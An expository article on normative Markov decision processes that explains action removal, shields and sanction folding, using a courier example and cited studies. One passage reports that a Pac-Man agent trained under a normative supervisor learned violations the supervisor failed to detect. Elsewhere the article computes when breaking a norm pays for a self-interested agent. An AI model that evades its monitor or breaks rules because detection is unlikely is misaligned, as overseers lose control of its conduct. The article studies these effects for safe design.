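# Reducing normative decision processes to ordinary Markov decision processes

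## What does a normative decision process add to an ordinary Markov decision process?

A normative Markov decision process (NMDP) models an agent that makes a series of choices under uncertainty and under rules. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated choice in artificial intelligence, with a set of norms, the sanctions for detected violations, and the probability of detection. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs share one environment, developed the model from 2010 onwards to work out when a self-interested agent would obey a rule and when it would gain by breaking it.

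Most planning and learning algorithms work on ordinary MDPs, so there is good reason to convert an NMDP back into an MDP, either by deleting the actions that break norms or by subtracting the expected sanctions from the reward. Another approach tracks violations separately from the reward and either limits them or gives avoiding them priority over the reward. What each method preserves depends on what the norms added to the MDP.

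### The ordinary process

An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual definitions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s) is the number that the agent receives for being in state s. The discount factor, here always below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

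Suppose a courier makes repeated trips from a depot. On each trip she can use a bus lane, which is quick and earns a reward of 10, or the ordinary road, which earns 6. Each trip is one step and ends back at the depot. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward on the next trip counts for nine-tenths of the same reward on this one.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns a single action to each state, while a randomised one gives each action a probability. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it earns on average. If the courier always takes the road, she earns 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 and so on, which sums to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. If she always takes the lane, the same sum gives 100. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin before each trip, the value is 80.

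The best attainable value from each state, V*, satisfies an equation that Li and colleagues write as

V*(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′).

In words, the best value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows the best action. This equation implies that an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. Putting two different guesses at V* into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. Repeating the substitution therefore drives every guess towards the same function, which is the equation's only solution. A policy that randomises in some state obtains a weighted average of the values of the actions it mixes, and this average cannot exceed the value of the best of them. An agent that picks one best action in every state therefore does as well as any agent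 that randomises. Remembering the past does not help either, because the present state already determines the probabilities of everything to come.

In an ordinary MDP, a randomised policy can be optimal when two actions are equally good, but it then ties with deterministic policies. So if only a randomised policy can meet some norm-governed goal, no ordinary MDP on the same states will have that policy as its only optimal one.

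### Norms, sanctions and detection

The courier's MDP gives taking the bus lane a reward of 10 but doesn't mark it as forbidden. A normative decision process adds a norm to do this. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi's *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (2014) defines a norm as a tuple ⟨δ, X, E, σ⟩. δ is the norm's type, either obligation or prohibition. X is the normative context, the set of states in which the norm applies. E is a subset of X containing the target states, which the norm requires or forbids. σ is the sanction.

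These parts determine which states violate the norm. If the norm is a prohibition, the violating states are those in E. If it is an obligation, they are the states in X that lie outside E, because the norm applies there but the agent is not in a required state. No state outside X violates the norm.

The definition attaches norms to states, but the courier's offence looks like an action. The offence fits the definition if the state records the route of the current trip. There are then two states, "lane" and "road", and each choice leads with certainty to the matching state. The rewards of 10 and 6 now belong to the states. The norm is a prohibition whose context X contains both states and whose target set E contains only "lane". An obligation to be on the road, with the same context, would give the same violating state. If the prohibition held only in the daytime, the state would also have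 to record the hour, and X would contain only the daytime states.

A sanction in this definition combines a penalty function, which gives the size of the penalty in each state, with an enforced transition, which moves the offender to another state. In the 2014 simulation, agents travel along lanes that each have a required direction, and a detected offender loses reward and has to turn to face the right way. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) explain in *Representing and Evaluating Electronic Contracts with Normative Markov Decision Processes* that sanctions of this kind lower the transgressor's utility and may also put the transgressor in a state where its capabilities are more limited. The courier could face a fine, or she could lose her van for a week.

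Finally, the detection function D gives the probability that the enforcer notices a violation of a given norm in a given state. For the courier it is 0.2, so the enforcer notices one lane trip in five on average. If detections are independent from trip to trip, her chance of making ten lane trips unnoticed is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent.

*Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) defines a normative decision process as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, N, D⟩. The first four items are the states, actions, transition function and reward function of an MDP. The tuple adds only two items, the set of norms N and the detection function D, though each norm has its own context, targets and sanction.

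The detection function describes the enforcer, and the agent may not know it. Meneguzzi and colleagues tested what happens when the agent is wrong, using a small grid with one no-parking cell. Stopping there brings a reward of 0.5 if undetected and a penalty of 1 if detected. They trained eleven agents, each on a different detection probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then tested them all with a true probability of 0.5. Agents that had assumed too little detection received less reward than they expected because they were sanctioned more often than they had assumed. Those that had assumed too much complied more than their own interest required and did not learn this from experience. This asymmetry does not depend on the details of the toy grid, because an agent that never breaks a norm cannot observe how rarely violations are detected.

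Li and colleagues let the agents learn about enforcement by trial and error. In their version, a legal parking cell earns 20, and an illegal one earns 50 if undetected and −100 if detected. The two cells are in mirror-image positions on the grid, so the rest of the journey affects both choices equally, and their expected rewards match when the detection probability is 0.2. Agents that used SARSA, a common learning algorithm, switched from illegal to legal parking at a probability of about 0.22. Agents that used Q-learning, another standard algorithm, had trouble choosing between the two cells when there was no enforcement, which the researchers could not yet explain.

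### Preventing violations and punishing them

*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2006) distinguishes two ways a rule-maker can secure compliance. Regimentation makes violation impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible and specifies a reaction. For the bus lane, a barrier that opens only for buses is regimentation, and a camera that catches one van in five is enforcement. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, using the terms "regimented" and "regulated".

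Grossi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three games of chess that have the same rules but enforce them differently. In the first, a chess program regiments the rules by accepting only legal moves, so a player cannot move a rook like a bishop. In the second, an automatic referee spots every illegal move and reacts to it. Legal play may still be the sensible choice, but a player could make an illegal move on purpose to distract the opponent or signal something. In the third, a human referee sometimes misses illegal moves, so they may go unpunished, and a player's honesty carries information that it did not carry in the other two games.

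The last two games correspond to detection probabilities of 1 and of less than 1. The first does not correspond to any value of D, because regimentation removes the agent's choice. An agent that is certain to be punished can still break the norm, and will if the gain exceeds the sanction. Grossi and colleagues remark that a regimented norm is "just a fact" from the agent's point of view. In their formal account, implementing a set of norms means enforcing those that are not regimented, and enforcement consists of further norms about checking and reacting. If the designer regiments every norm, there are none left to enforce.

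Grossi and colleagues give two reasons why a designer might allow violations. First, regimentation can make ordinary activity cumbersome. For example, a postal service could rule out the delivery of damaged parcels by having every addressee open the parcel in front of the deliverer, but this would take a lot of time. Second, violations can be useful to the society in which they occur. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a few norms and enforce the others.

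Grossi and colleagues assume that the designer of an electronic institution programs the enforcers, so every violation meets a reaction. In the NMDP literature, by contrast, Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that perfect monitoring of a large, realistic system is probably impossible or too expensive. In a 2014 simulation by Fagundes and colleagues with ten agents on the lanes, the enforcer's income from penalties, minus its costs, peaked at a detection probability of only 0.03, which the researchers warn could leave serious coordination problems. That figure means little outside the simulation, because they stipulated a monitoring cost that grows exponentially with the detection probability. The more robust point is that an enforcer that pays for each increase in monitoring will often settle for less than certain detection, and the model needs a D below 1 to describe this.

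### From 2010 to 2016

The line of work began with *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (2010), a two-page paper by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski that does not use the term NMDP. In it, a norm governs an action in a state, and the reaction to a violation changes which actions the offender can take or where those actions are likely to lead. There is no separate penalty figure, so a sanction affects the agent only by worsening its prospects. The paper already includes both ways of compiling norms into an MDP, and a single agent uses them both. If the agent is not willing to consider breaking a norm, it deletes the offending action. For each norm it is willing to consider breaking, it copies its original MDP and changes the copy to reflect the effects of the sanction. A violating action then leads into the copy with the probability of detection, and otherwise continues in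 the original.

The name NMDP came two years later, when Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012), writing about electronic contracts, presented it as an extension of the MDP that represents norms explicitly. They wanted a rational agent to work out, before signing a contract, how much it can expect to gain and how likely it is to break the terms. They supplied an algorithm that identifies which states violate norms and a method for calculating the risk of violation under a particular policy. Their case study was a simulated aerospace market in which an engine manufacturer weighs sets of contracts with airlines and parts suppliers. By then, norms applied to states, and sanctions combined a penalty with an enforced transition.

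Later papers changed the definitions. Meneguzzi and colleagues replaced the sets X and E with logical conditions, added the roles of the agents to whom a norm applies, and dropped the enforced transition. Li and colleagues let the detection probability change over time, so an enforcer could tighten or relax its monitoring, and acknowledged that the earlier model was slightly more expressive about sanctions.

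| Version | What a norm governs | Sanction | Detection probability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagundes and colleagues, 2010 | An action in a state | Changed options and transition probabilities | The norm |
| Fagundes and colleagues, 2014 | A set of states within a context | Penalty and enforced transition | The norm and the state |
| Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2014 | States that meet a logical condition, for agents in certain roles | Penalty | The norm |
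| Li and colleagues, 2016 | As in the row above | Penalty | The norm and the time |

These differences affect how hard the translation is. A penalty is already a number, so it is easy to combine with a reward, while an enforced transition changes where the agent can go next. A detection probability that changes over time breaks the Markov condition unless the state records the time.

*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest statement of the framework. It represents obligations and prohibitions as penalties on states and as constraints on which states an agent can reach. It also introduces norm-compliant and self-interested agents, and uses them to measure how much an agent loses by following norms and how norms affect the complexity of its reasoning.

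The tuple lists states, actions, rewards, norms and detection probabilities, but it does not define what counts as a good policy. The two agent types supply that definition. A norm-compliant courier always takes the road and collects 60, however small the fine. A self-interested courier compares 60 with what the lane yields after sanctions, and takes the lane if the fine is low enough. If sanctions were never applied, the simplest measure of what the norm-compliant courier gives up would be the difference between 100 and 60. "The optimal policy of the NMDP" has a definite meaning only once an agent type has been chosen, and only then can we ask whether a translation preserved that policy.

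### Three standards for a translation

Suppose that choice has been made and someone has turned the NMDP into an ordinary MDP, called the compiled MDP. At a minimum, the compiled MDP should have the same optimal policies as the NMDP. If always taking the road is the only acceptable policy under the norm, it should also be the only optimal policy of the compiled MDP. This is enough for an agent that solves the problem exactly and then acts on the solution.

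A stricter standard requires the compiled MDP to rank all policies, including the bad ones, in the same order as the original model. For example, a dispatcher might consider any use of the bus lane disqualifying, so that a courier who takes it on one trip in a hundred is as unacceptable as one who takes it daily. With the lane's reward changed from 10 to −1,000, always taking the road is still the unique optimum. But the compiled MDP now ranks the occasional offender far above the daily one, while the dispatcher ranks them equally. The difference matters when the agent might not reach the optimum, as with a learning algorithm that stops early, or when someone has to choose between two imperfect policies. A translation that keeps the full ranking also keeps the optimal policies, provided that both models contain the same policies. Deleting an action removes every policy that uses it, so the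 compiled MDP can no longer reproduce the full ranking.

The remaining standard concerns information about which norm the agent broke, which a compiled MDP can lose even if it ranks every policy correctly. If a trip shows a reward of 6, the courier may have taken the lawful road, or she may have taken the lane and had 4 deducted. When several norms are in force, a single deduction could come from breaking any of them. The calculation of violation risk by Fagundes and colleagues in 2012 depends on knowing which states violate which norms, and nobody can recover that from the rewards alone.

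## What happens when forbidden actions are simply removed?

The most direct way to turn an NMDP into an ordinary MDP is to delete the actions that the norms rule out. Under Fagundes and colleagues' 2010 rule, an agent deletes a prohibited action from the state in which the norm applies. If a norm requires an action there, the agent deletes all the others. For a courier who can take either the bus lane or the road, prohibiting the bus lane and requiring the road both leave only the road.

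What remains is an ordinary MDP, since an MDP can offer different actions in different states. The rewards do not change, and neither do the transition probabilities of the actions that survive. If A′(s) is the set of actions left in state s, the best attainable value satisfies the same equation as before, except that the maximum runs only over A′(s). Every policy of the compiled MDP is also a policy of the original and earns the same total in both. The policies that have disappeared are those that choose a forbidden action in some state. The optimum of the compiled MDP is therefore the best norm-compliant policy, and any standard algorithm can find it. (If a norm has a deadline, the state must first record the time.)

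In the 2010 design, the agent also makes these deletions in the copies of the MDP that represent the situation after a sanction. If the courier will consider using the bus lane but never parking on the pavement, pavement parking stays unavailable after she loses her van for a bus-lane offence.

An obligation shrinks the problem more than a prohibition does, because it leaves the agent only one action. Scheutz and Little use this to speed up learning in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent infers from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states, and must then take those it has inferred to be obligatory. However, it can mistake an action that every expert takes out of habit for an obligation.

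### Norms about states

When norms apply to states, as in the later versions of the NMDP, the agent has to work out which actions could take it into a violating state. It also has to look more than one step ahead, because a lawful action can lead to a state where every available action is unlawful. The following procedure does both.

1. Delete every violating state.
2. In each remaining state, delete every action that has a positive probability of leading to a deleted state.
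3. Delete every remaining state that has no actions left.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The procedure ends because there are finitely many states and each return to step 2 follows the deletion of at least one. A state in which the task is finished needs an action that leads back to the same state, or step 3 will delete it as a dead end.

In an example of the procedure, the courier's map has five places, and she moves one place at a time. The bus lane is the only violating state.

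| State | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Take the lane | Bus lane |
| Depot | Take the road | Road |
| Depot | Take the alley | Alley |
| Road | Return | Depot |
| Alley | Go on | Slip road |
| Alley | Turn back | Depot |
| Slip road | Merge | Depot with probability 0.9, bus lane with probability 0.1 |
| Bus lane | Return | Depot |

Step 1 deletes the bus lane. Step 2 deletes "take the lane" at the depot, which always leads to the bus lane, and "merge" on the slip road, which leads there one time in ten. The slip road now has no actions, so step 3 deletes it. On the second pass, step 2 deletes "go on" in the alley, because it leads to the slip road. The alley still has "turn back", so step 3 has nothing to delete and the procedure stops. The compiled MDP contains the depot, the road and the alley. The courier can still enter the alley, but the only action available there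 is "turn back".

Going on from the alley breaks no norm in itself, so a filter that checked only the next state would allow it. But one step later, no action would be certain to keep the courier out of the bus lane.

The procedure removes exactly the actions that must go to guarantee compliance. The first pass removes every action that could immediately cause a violation. If a state has no actions left, the agent cannot rule out a violation from there, so the next pass removes any action that might lead to that state, and later passes do the same. Each remaining action leads only to lawful states with at least one action of their own, so the agent can continue forever without breaking a norm. If the starting state is deleted, no policy is certain to comply. The procedure ignores how likely a violation is, so it removes an action with a one-in-a-million chance of entering the bus lane as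 well as one that is certain to enter it.

### The cost of compliance

Deleting actions can lower the best attainable value but cannot raise it, because every policy that remains was already available. The loss from compliance is the fall in optimal value from the starting state. For the courier with two routes, it is 100 − 60 = 40 in discounted total, or 4 a trip. Fagundes and colleagues measured a quantity of this kind in 2016, the "cost of norm abidance".

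The losses from separate norms cannot simply be added together. If the courier had two bus lanes to choose from, each worth 10 a trip, she would lose nothing if either one were banned, but 40 if both were. We can therefore calculate the loss from a whole set of norms, or from adding one norm to the others, but a norm has no fixed loss of its own.

To measure accurately how much performance an agent loses to a ban, we must also find the best policy that obeys it. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) tested norms on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player clears a maze of food pellets while avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while. The agent learned to play without norms, and then, during play, a separate program called the normative supervisor blocked moves that broke the norms. With norms against eating ghosts, the agent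 still won 90.6 per cent of 1,000 games. When Neufeld also banned it from the cells that held power pellets, it won 13.9 per cent, and when the ban covered the whole regions around those cells, it won none.

Compliance itself explains the last result, because the banned regions contained food pellets that Pac-Man needed to win. The 13.9 per cent is harder to interpret. A player can win without power pellets, but the ban created eight more places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man. The agent was also following a policy that took no account of the ban. When the supervisor blocked its preferred move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still, and it could stay there until a ghost caught it. An agent that had solved the game again with the banned moves removed might have done much better.

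### Masks and shields

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, removing actions is called masking or shielding. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. When the agent picks from a list of actions, the shield can be a mask that marks some as unavailable. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the shield may project it onto the safe range. The textbook adds that the part of the agent that estimates values should learn from the action carried out. Otherwise, it would attribute the replacement's results to the blocked action.

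*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions, which is the same as A′(s). The shielded agent takes the action it chose if that action is allowed. Otherwise, an agent that uses Q-learning can take the allowed action with the highest estimated value.

An agent trained with the mask from the start learns in the compiled MDP and can in principle reach that MDP's optimum. If the mask is added only after training, the agent will still comply, but it may do so as clumsily as the Pac-Man agent that stood still.

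The theory is settled for a designer who knows the transition function and tolerates no risk. Such a designer can use the classical shield, which blocks any action that could later lead to a bad state, however small the probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, restate a known theorem that this shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with one that was already safe. They also point out that such a strict shield may block most actions.

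The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model of a grid world, computes the risk of every state-action pair, and gives the learner a mask at each training step. The user does not have to write or look at the model.

Shielding is harder without a complete model at the start. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates the MDP from experience and updates the shield as data arrive. The agent sometimes has to explore actions that the current shield does not allow, so safety can conflict with learning. An older method, probabilistic logic shielding, needs no full model but typically checks only one or a few steps ahead, so it could let the courier go on from the alley. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends this method by training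 an estimator of the probability that a whole multi-step manoeuvre will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer and matched the older method's task performance. However, an estimated probability does not provide the certainty that the deletion procedure does.

Gaps in a mask can do harm during training. Neufeld also trained Pac-Man with unlawful moves blocked. This worked in perfect conditions, but in harder ones the blocking was either ineffective or taught the agent to commit violations that the supervisor did not detect. One such gap occurs when Pac-Man and a ghost step onto a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The pellet makes the ghost edible and Pac-Man eats it, although the ghost was not edible when the supervisor approved the move. The deletion procedure would close this gap if the model included the coincidence, because step 2 checks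 every state that a move could lead to.

### When no lawful action is left

Removing forbidden actions can leave the agent with no actions to choose from when norms conflict. If one norm obliges the courier to take the road and another closes the road to vans while a school is emptying, the 2010 rule removes the lane under the first norm and the road under the second. A sanction can also leave her with no lawful action, for example if she loses her van for a week while another norm obliges her to deliver by van.

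The designer can settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the norms. In Neufeld's supervisor, when two norms conflict, only the higher-priority one removes actions. Priorities help less with what Neufeld calls normative deadlock, where the agent's surroundings leave it no compliant action. For example, two edible ghosts can close in on Pac-Man from both ends of a corridor, so that every available action breaks the norm against eating them.

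In a deadlock, the supervisor stops filtering and recommends the actions that break the fewest norms. Neufeld tested this by adding a second norm that protected only the blue ghost, so eating the blue ghost broke two norms and eating the orange one broke one. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.034 orange ghosts per game. The deletion procedure instead deletes the deadlocked position and every action that might lead there, without comparing violations.

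Chance alone can also leave a state with no actions. If roadworks divert 5 per cent of the courier's road trips into the bus lane, both routes can lead to a violating state, so step 2 deletes them both. The depot then has no actions, so step 3 deletes it and no policy remains. This happens even though taking the road is much less likely to put her in the bus lane than choosing the lane, which would put her there every time.

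The procedure's result is correct, because no policy is certain to comply. Even if the courier always chooses the road, her chance of completing 100 trips without entering the bus lane is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 per cent. Such small uncertainties are common in models of the physical world. In the 2014 traffic simulation by Fagundes and colleagues, every action fails with probability 0.01 and leaves the agent where it was, so an agent facing the wrong way in a lane has no action that is certain to correct this.

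### Norms that apply after a violation

Some norms, which logicians call contrary-to-duty norms, come into force only when the agent has broken another norm. A standard example, which Neufeld takes from the philosophical literature, is that one ought not to murder, but anyone who does ought to murder gently. A milder pair of norms for the courier might be to keep out of the bus lane and, if in it, to leave at the next exit.

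The second norm applies only in the bus lane, and action removal deletes that state. The norm therefore has no effect on the compiled MDP, which would be the same if the norm required the courier to stay in the lane as long as possible. This does no harm while she stays out of the lane, but if a diversion or a wrong map puts her there, her policy specifies no action for that state.

Neufeld gave Pac-Man a norm of this kind: if it eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In one recorded deadlock, the supervisor had rated every available action equally bad. With the new norm, it recommended only standing still, because moving would have broken two norms. Once again, the supervisor could make this choice only because the violating actions had not been removed.

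Under some contrary-to-duty norms, the agent may break the first norm as often as it likes, because obeying the second makes up for each violation. Suppose couriers must keep out of the bus lane, but any courier who uses it must pay a toll of 1, which makes up for the violation. A lane trip with the toll earns 9 and is acceptable to the rule-maker, but removal deletes it and leaves the courier with at most 6. The compiled MDP then lacks the best acceptable policy, so removal fails even the minimum standard for a translation in this case.

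Removing forbidden actions also makes it impossible to distinguish a courier who used a forbidden lane once last year from one who used it a hundred times, because the compiled MDP contains neither courier's policy. A very large penalty per violation might deter both couriers as effectively as removal does, and it would penalize the second courier more.

### Minimising the probability of violation

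When no policy is certain to comply, the usual fix is to find the policies that minimize the probability of a violation and then choose the most rewarding of them. Heck and colleagues define V_min(s) as the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from s. They call an action safe in s if taking it leaves that probability unchanged, meaning the average V_min of the states it leads to equals V_min(s). If V_min(s) is 0, these are the actions the deletion procedure keeps, and otherwise they are the least risky actions available.

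If the courier makes a single trip, the repair sensibly has her choose the road, because the road carries a 5 per cent risk of ending up in the bus lane and choosing the lane makes it certain. The same definition fails if the trips go on for ever. She will be in the bus lane sooner or later even if she always chooses the road, so V_min at the depot is 1. Choosing the lane also gives a probability of 1, so both actions count as safe, and she takes the lane on every trip because its reward is higher.

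A finite horizon only partly helps. Over a ten-trip day, always choosing the road gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one violation, whereas choosing the lane makes one certain. But after the first diversion, the day already contains a violation, so she has no further reason to avoid the lane. Minimising the expected discounted number of violations works better. With the discount factor of 0.9, that number is 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 for the road and 10 for the lane.

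Whichever quantity the designer minimises, this is no longer removal in the original sense, because the agent keeps actions that can break the norm. The designer also needs to know how probable each outcome is, whereas deletion required knowing only which outcomes were possible. An error in the estimated 5 per cent could change which actions remain. The model now has a second objective that ranks above the reward, so a slightly riskier policy loses to a safer one, however much more reward it would bring.

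A designer might prefer to tolerate violations up to some fixed probability. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their example can be adapted to the courier. Traffic lights send her to a north or a south junction with equal probability, and at either one she can choose whether to turn into the bus lane. The dispatcher tolerates a violation probability of up to one half, so she may plan to use the lane at either junction but not both. If a shield blocks the lane at either junction, it interferes with an acceptable plan. If it blocks the lane at neither, it allows the plan to use the lane at both, which is certain to break the norm. Giving the shield a record of her past moves does not help, because the record does not include what she would have done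 at the junction she did not reach.

One compromise, the δ-shield, allows an action if its risk is within a set factor of the lowest risk available in that state. It judges each step separately, so the risks can accumulate. In a small example from Heck and colleagues, the agent could keep its total risk to 10 per cent, but a series of choices that a δ-shield allows raises it to 27.1 per cent. Their alternative starts with the safest actions and adds permissions one at a time, each tied to a particular history. It keeps an addition only if the riskiest policy then allowed is still within the limit. In their experiments this was significantly more permissive than the other safe shields, although it can require storing many histories. The result also depends on the order of the additions, so if the designer first permits the lane at the north junction, the shield can never permit it at the south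 one.

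## How are fines and other sanctions folded into rewards and transitions?

Action removal suits an agent that has already decided to obey, but a self-interested courier is still deciding whether to obey, so her model has to keep the bus lane available and include the consequences of using it. Sanction folding includes these consequences by subtracting the expected penalty from the reward of each violating state and adjusting the transition probabilities for the chance that the enforcer intervenes.

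### The compiled reward and transitions

Fagundes and colleagues (2014) write ρ(s) for the penalty in state s and φ(s) for the state to which the enforcer moves the offender. To turn these into an ordinary reward and transition function, we must fix the order of events within a step. Suppose the agent arrives in state s and collects R(s). The enforcer then inspects the state and detects a violation of norm q with probability D(q, s). If it detects one, the agent immediately incurs the penalty ρ_q(s) and is moved to φ_q(s). Otherwise, the agent's action a determines the next state.

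Let N(s) be the set of norms that state s violates. The compiled reward is the original reward minus, for each of these norms, the detection probability times the penalty:

R_c(s) = R(s) − Σ_{q in N(s)} D(q, s) ρ_q(s).

With a fine of 15, the courier's reward for a lane trip falls from 10 to 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7. If the trip also broke a noise rule with a fine of 10 and a detection probability of 0.1, the reward would fall by another 1. The two reductions add up in this way whether one camera catches both offences together or two wardens work separately, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

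The compiled transition function is a mixture of the normal move and the enforced one. For a state that violates a single norm q,

P_c(s′ | s, a) = (1 − D(q, s)) P(s′ | s, a) + D(q, s) F_q(s′ | s),

where F_q(s′ | s) is 1 if s′ is the state φ_q(s) and 0 otherwise. If the sanction is only a fine, the enforcer moves nobody and P_c is the same as P.

When a state violates two norms that both have enforced transitions, the probability of an enforced transition depends on how often the two violations are detected together. Suppose each has a detection probability of 0.2. If a single camera always catches both offences or neither, the courier is moved with probability 0.2. If two wardens work independently, she is moved with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The designer therefore needs the joint detection probabilities and a rule for which transition applies when the enforcer detects both offences.

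### Why the expected total stays the same

Folding replaces an uncertain fine with its average, so the courier's earnings on a given trip usually differ from the compiled reward. But her expected discounted total is the same in both models, whichever policy she follows.

1. Take any policy that chooses actions according to the present state, possibly at random. P_c(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ in the NMDP once we average over whether the enforcer notices a violation. Both models start in the same state, so they give every state the same probability at step 1, and therefore at step 2, and so on.
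2. Let d_q be 1 if the enforcer notices the violation of norm q at a given step, and 0 if it does not. In the NMDP, the agent's net reward in state s is R(s) minus the sum of d_q ρ_q(s) over the violated norms. The average of d_q in that state is D(q, s), so the average net reward is R_c(s).
3. The expected reward at each step is therefore equal in the two models. Multiplying by the discount for that step and adding up the steps gives equal totals. (The infinite sum causes no trouble, because the rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1.)

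The last step uses linearity of expectation, which holds even when the quantities in the sum depend on each other, as they often do here. If the courier loses her van today, she earns less tomorrow, but the average total is still the sum of the daily averages.

Folding preserves every policy's expected total, so the compiled MDP also ranks all policies as a self-interested agent would. Folding therefore meets the stricter of the two standards about policies, which action removal cannot, but only for self-interested agents. If a norm-compliant courier solved the compiled MDP with a fine of 15, the resulting policy would have her use the bus lane.

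The proof relies on three assumptions. First, the agent must be risk-neutral, caring only about the average total reward. A fine of 20 with a one-in-five chance of detection and a fine of 400 with a one-in-a-hundred chance produce the same compiled reward, although a courier who could not afford to lose 400 would treat them differently. Second, whoever compiles the model must know the detection probabilities. Third, those probabilities must stay fixed whatever the agent does.

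### Fines and the break-even point

If the courier always takes the lane, a fine of 15 leaves her with 7 a trip, or a discounted total of 70. The road gives her a total of 60, so she breaks the norm. A fine of 25 leaves the lane worth 5 a trip, or 50 in total, so she complies. With a fine of 20, both routes are worth 6 a trip.

The expected fine is the detection probability times the fine. It acts as a price for using the lane, and it deters her if it exceeds her gain from the violation. Her gain is 4 a trip and the detection probability is 0.2, so the break-even fine is 4 / 0.2 = 20. If the fine is instead fixed at 25, the break-even detection probability is 4 / 25 = 0.16.

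The break-even point also depends on when she pays. If she pays one trip later, discounting reduces the fine's present cost to nine-tenths of its amount, and the break-even fine rises to 4 / (0.2 × 0.9), or about 22.2. A fine of 21 would deter her if she had to pay immediately, but not if she paid one trip later. Many real fines arrive late, so a compiled reward that assumes immediate payment will overstate how much they deter.

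Gössling, Humpe and colleagues (2021), in *Parking violations as an economic gamble for public space*, made this kind of comparison for Freiburg, Germany. They used 181,735 parking violations registered in 2019 and interviews with the regulatory agency and its enforcement officers. They divided the city into hexagons and estimated the probability of a fine in each hexagon for each hour. Not paying the parking fee was economically rational in 86.1 per cent of hexagon-hours in the inner city and 99.9 per cent in the surrounding areas.

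In NMDP terms, each hexagon-hour is a state with its own detection probability. An average for the whole city would hide the inner-city hours when paying was the better choice. The percentages describe what a driver who cared only about money should have done, not how many drivers actually paid.

### Sanctions that take away options

Suppose the enforcer replaces the fine with a suspension. A courier the camera catches in the lane keeps the 10 from that trip but sits out the next k trips, earning nothing. The enforced transition takes her to a state labelled "suspended, k trips left", and the number of trips left falls by one with each missed trip until she returns to the depot.

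Let V be the value of always taking the lane. She earns 10 now. With probability 0.8 she is back at the depot for the next trip, which is worth 0.9V today. With probability 0.2 she returns only after k more trips, which is worth 0.9^(k+1) V. So

V = 10 + 0.72V + 0.18 × 0.9^k V,

which gives V = 10 / (0.28 − 0.18 × 0.9^k). She has a real choice only at the depot, so it is enough to compare this value with the 60 from always taking the road.

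| Length of suspension | Value of always taking the lane |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1 trip | 84.7 |
| 2 trips | 74.5 |
| 3 trips | 67.2 |
| 4 trips | 61.8 |
| 5 trips | 57.6 |
| Permanent | 35.7 |

A suspension of four trips does not deter her, but one of five trips does.

We can check this against the break-even fine of 20. For a courier who otherwise takes the road, everything from the next trip onwards is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 today. A suspension of k trips reduces that to 54 × 0.9^k, so she loses 18.6 if k is 4 and 22.1 if k is 5. The break-even fine lies between these two losses.

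These equivalents hold only for this courier, because a suspension takes away whatever an agent would otherwise have earned. If both routes paid twice as much, the break-even fine would double to 40, but a suspension of five trips would still be just enough. The equivalents also depend on how patient she is. With a discount factor of 0.5, the road is worth 12 and the lane is worth 16.7 even if the first detection brings a permanent ban. No suspension could then deter her, although an immediate fine of 25 still would. A designer who wants to replace a suspension with a fine therefore has to solve the MDP first to find the value of the lost options.

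Diplomats' parking in New York illustrates both kinds of sanction. Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied diplomats' unpaid parking violations in *Corruption, Norms and Legal Enforcement*. According to the summary by Gössling and colleagues, diplomats accumulated 150,000 unpaid fines between 1997 and 2002. A fine that nobody has to pay adds nothing to the compiled reward, no matter how reliably wardens issue it. In 2002 the authorities gained the right to confiscate offenders' diplomatic licence plates, and unpaid violations dropped sharply.

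This fits the self-interested model. But Fisman and Miguel also found that diplomats from countries with high levels of corruption accumulated significantly more unpaid violations than others, although the same city was enforcing the same rules. The model does not explain this difference because it contains only the sanction, and diplomats evidently also differed in how willing they were to comply against their own interest.

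### Linked copies of the MDP

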